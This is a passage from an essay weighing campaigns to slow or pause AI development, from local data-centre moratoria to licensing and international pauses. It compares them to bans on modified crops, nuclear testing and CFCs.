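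Local moratoria are easy to win. American voters had decided 47 local measures on data centres by 4 November 2026, and 46 of the results favoured tighter control, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). A week later Boise, Idaho, banned "mega data centers", although nobody had applied to build one. Even closer votes tend to produce some restriction. The council in Memphis, Tennessee, split six to six on an 18-month moratorium and then passed one of 135 days. Local governments adopted more than 300 bans and moratoria between 2023 and the middle of 2026, most of them in 2026, according to *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026).

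These victories have hardly slowed AI. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that developers planned about 21 gigawatts of data centres in areas with moratoria, excluding a pause in Texas, but that only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be late. The industry expects to open 38 gigawatts in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Many moratoria don't cover the planned site, start after the permit is granted or expire too soon. Most are also in metropolitan areas, while developers are increasingly choosing rural areas for new facilities (Tilton 2026, *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*).

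Each ban on supersonic flight over land only kept the boom away from the people below, but together the bans left Concorde with so few routes that airlines lost interest. Data-centre bans would have to cover far more of the country to limit AI in the same way. New York has a statewide moratorium on very large new data centres, but other governors have been reluctant to copy it (Aton 2026, *Coming to a county near you*).

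A licensing law would give campaigners what their European predecessors had, a requirement that products be approved before sale. But Europe had required approval for modified crops since 1990, before most shoppers had heard of them. American campaigners would first have to get the requirement through Congress, against an industry that already sells the product. They would also have to avoid gaps in the law. If Congress used a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would not need a licence. And a rule about release would not stop a company from using an unreleased model to build the next one, which Amodei's proposed waiting period is meant to address.

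State AI laws could push companies towards a national rule, as Austria's ban on genetically modified maize helped push companies towards stricter European rules. The American precedent is less encouraging, because Congress overrode Vermont's law on labelling genetically modified food with a weaker national one.

An international pause on AI development faces the same difficulties as a ban on underground nuclear tests. Each of the two leading countries fears that the other will cheat, neither can easily check whether it has, and their citizens see no daily harm from the activity. The nuclear powers stopped testing underground only as the Cold War was ending.

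The 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing is a more hopeful comparison for a short AI pause. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing for almost three years without a treaty or inspectors, partly because each government wanted the others to stop and could resume if another did. A few AI companies or two governments could try something similar. But the Soviet Union prepared to resume testing while negotiations went on, and a secret AI project could gain even more from a rival's restraint.

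### Doubts about the analogy and about a pause

Some readers of Harrison's work thought he had chosen the wrong comparison. One argued that AI is more like the railways, because governments see it as essential to national competitiveness and its developers can afford to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying. Harrison replied that energy companies and weapons programmes also had a great deal at stake. He was right about the weapons, but the difference in money is real. Monsanto's market value in the late 1990s was about $47 billion in 2023 prices. Anthropic would spend that much on computing in about 14 months at its latest rate.

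The same critic thought campaigners would learn more from the treaties against ozone-damaging CFCs, where governments acted on a clear scientific consensus. Consensus would probably help, though the public also mobilised against CFCs. AI researchers also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, whereas chemists eventually agreed about ozone.

Opponents of a pause also have arguments that do not depend on history. A national pause would restrain only the companies that obey the law, so others could continue. A limit on training would also miss improvements that come from letting an existing model work for longer on each question. A pause could also delay cures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research as much as he expects, people would die because of a long pause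 without ever knowing that it had affected them, much as a delay to Golden Rice may harm children whose parents have never heard of it.

Supporters of a pause answer that a catastrophe would kill far more people than a delay, and that an extreme demand can make milder rules look reasonable. Extinction Rebellion, for example, called for Britain to reach net zero emissions by 2025, and the government adopted a target of 2050. The second argument is hard to test, because the government might have adopted the milder target anyway.

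The most serious difference between AI and the earlier technologies may be how fast AI changes. The test ban came nine years after the Bravo explosion, and the landmine treaty five years after its campaign began. Bombs and landmines changed during those years, but the treaties still applied to them. Amodei says that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, partly because it now helps build its successors. If a campaign took nine years to win a limit on today's training methods, developers might have stopped using those methods by then.
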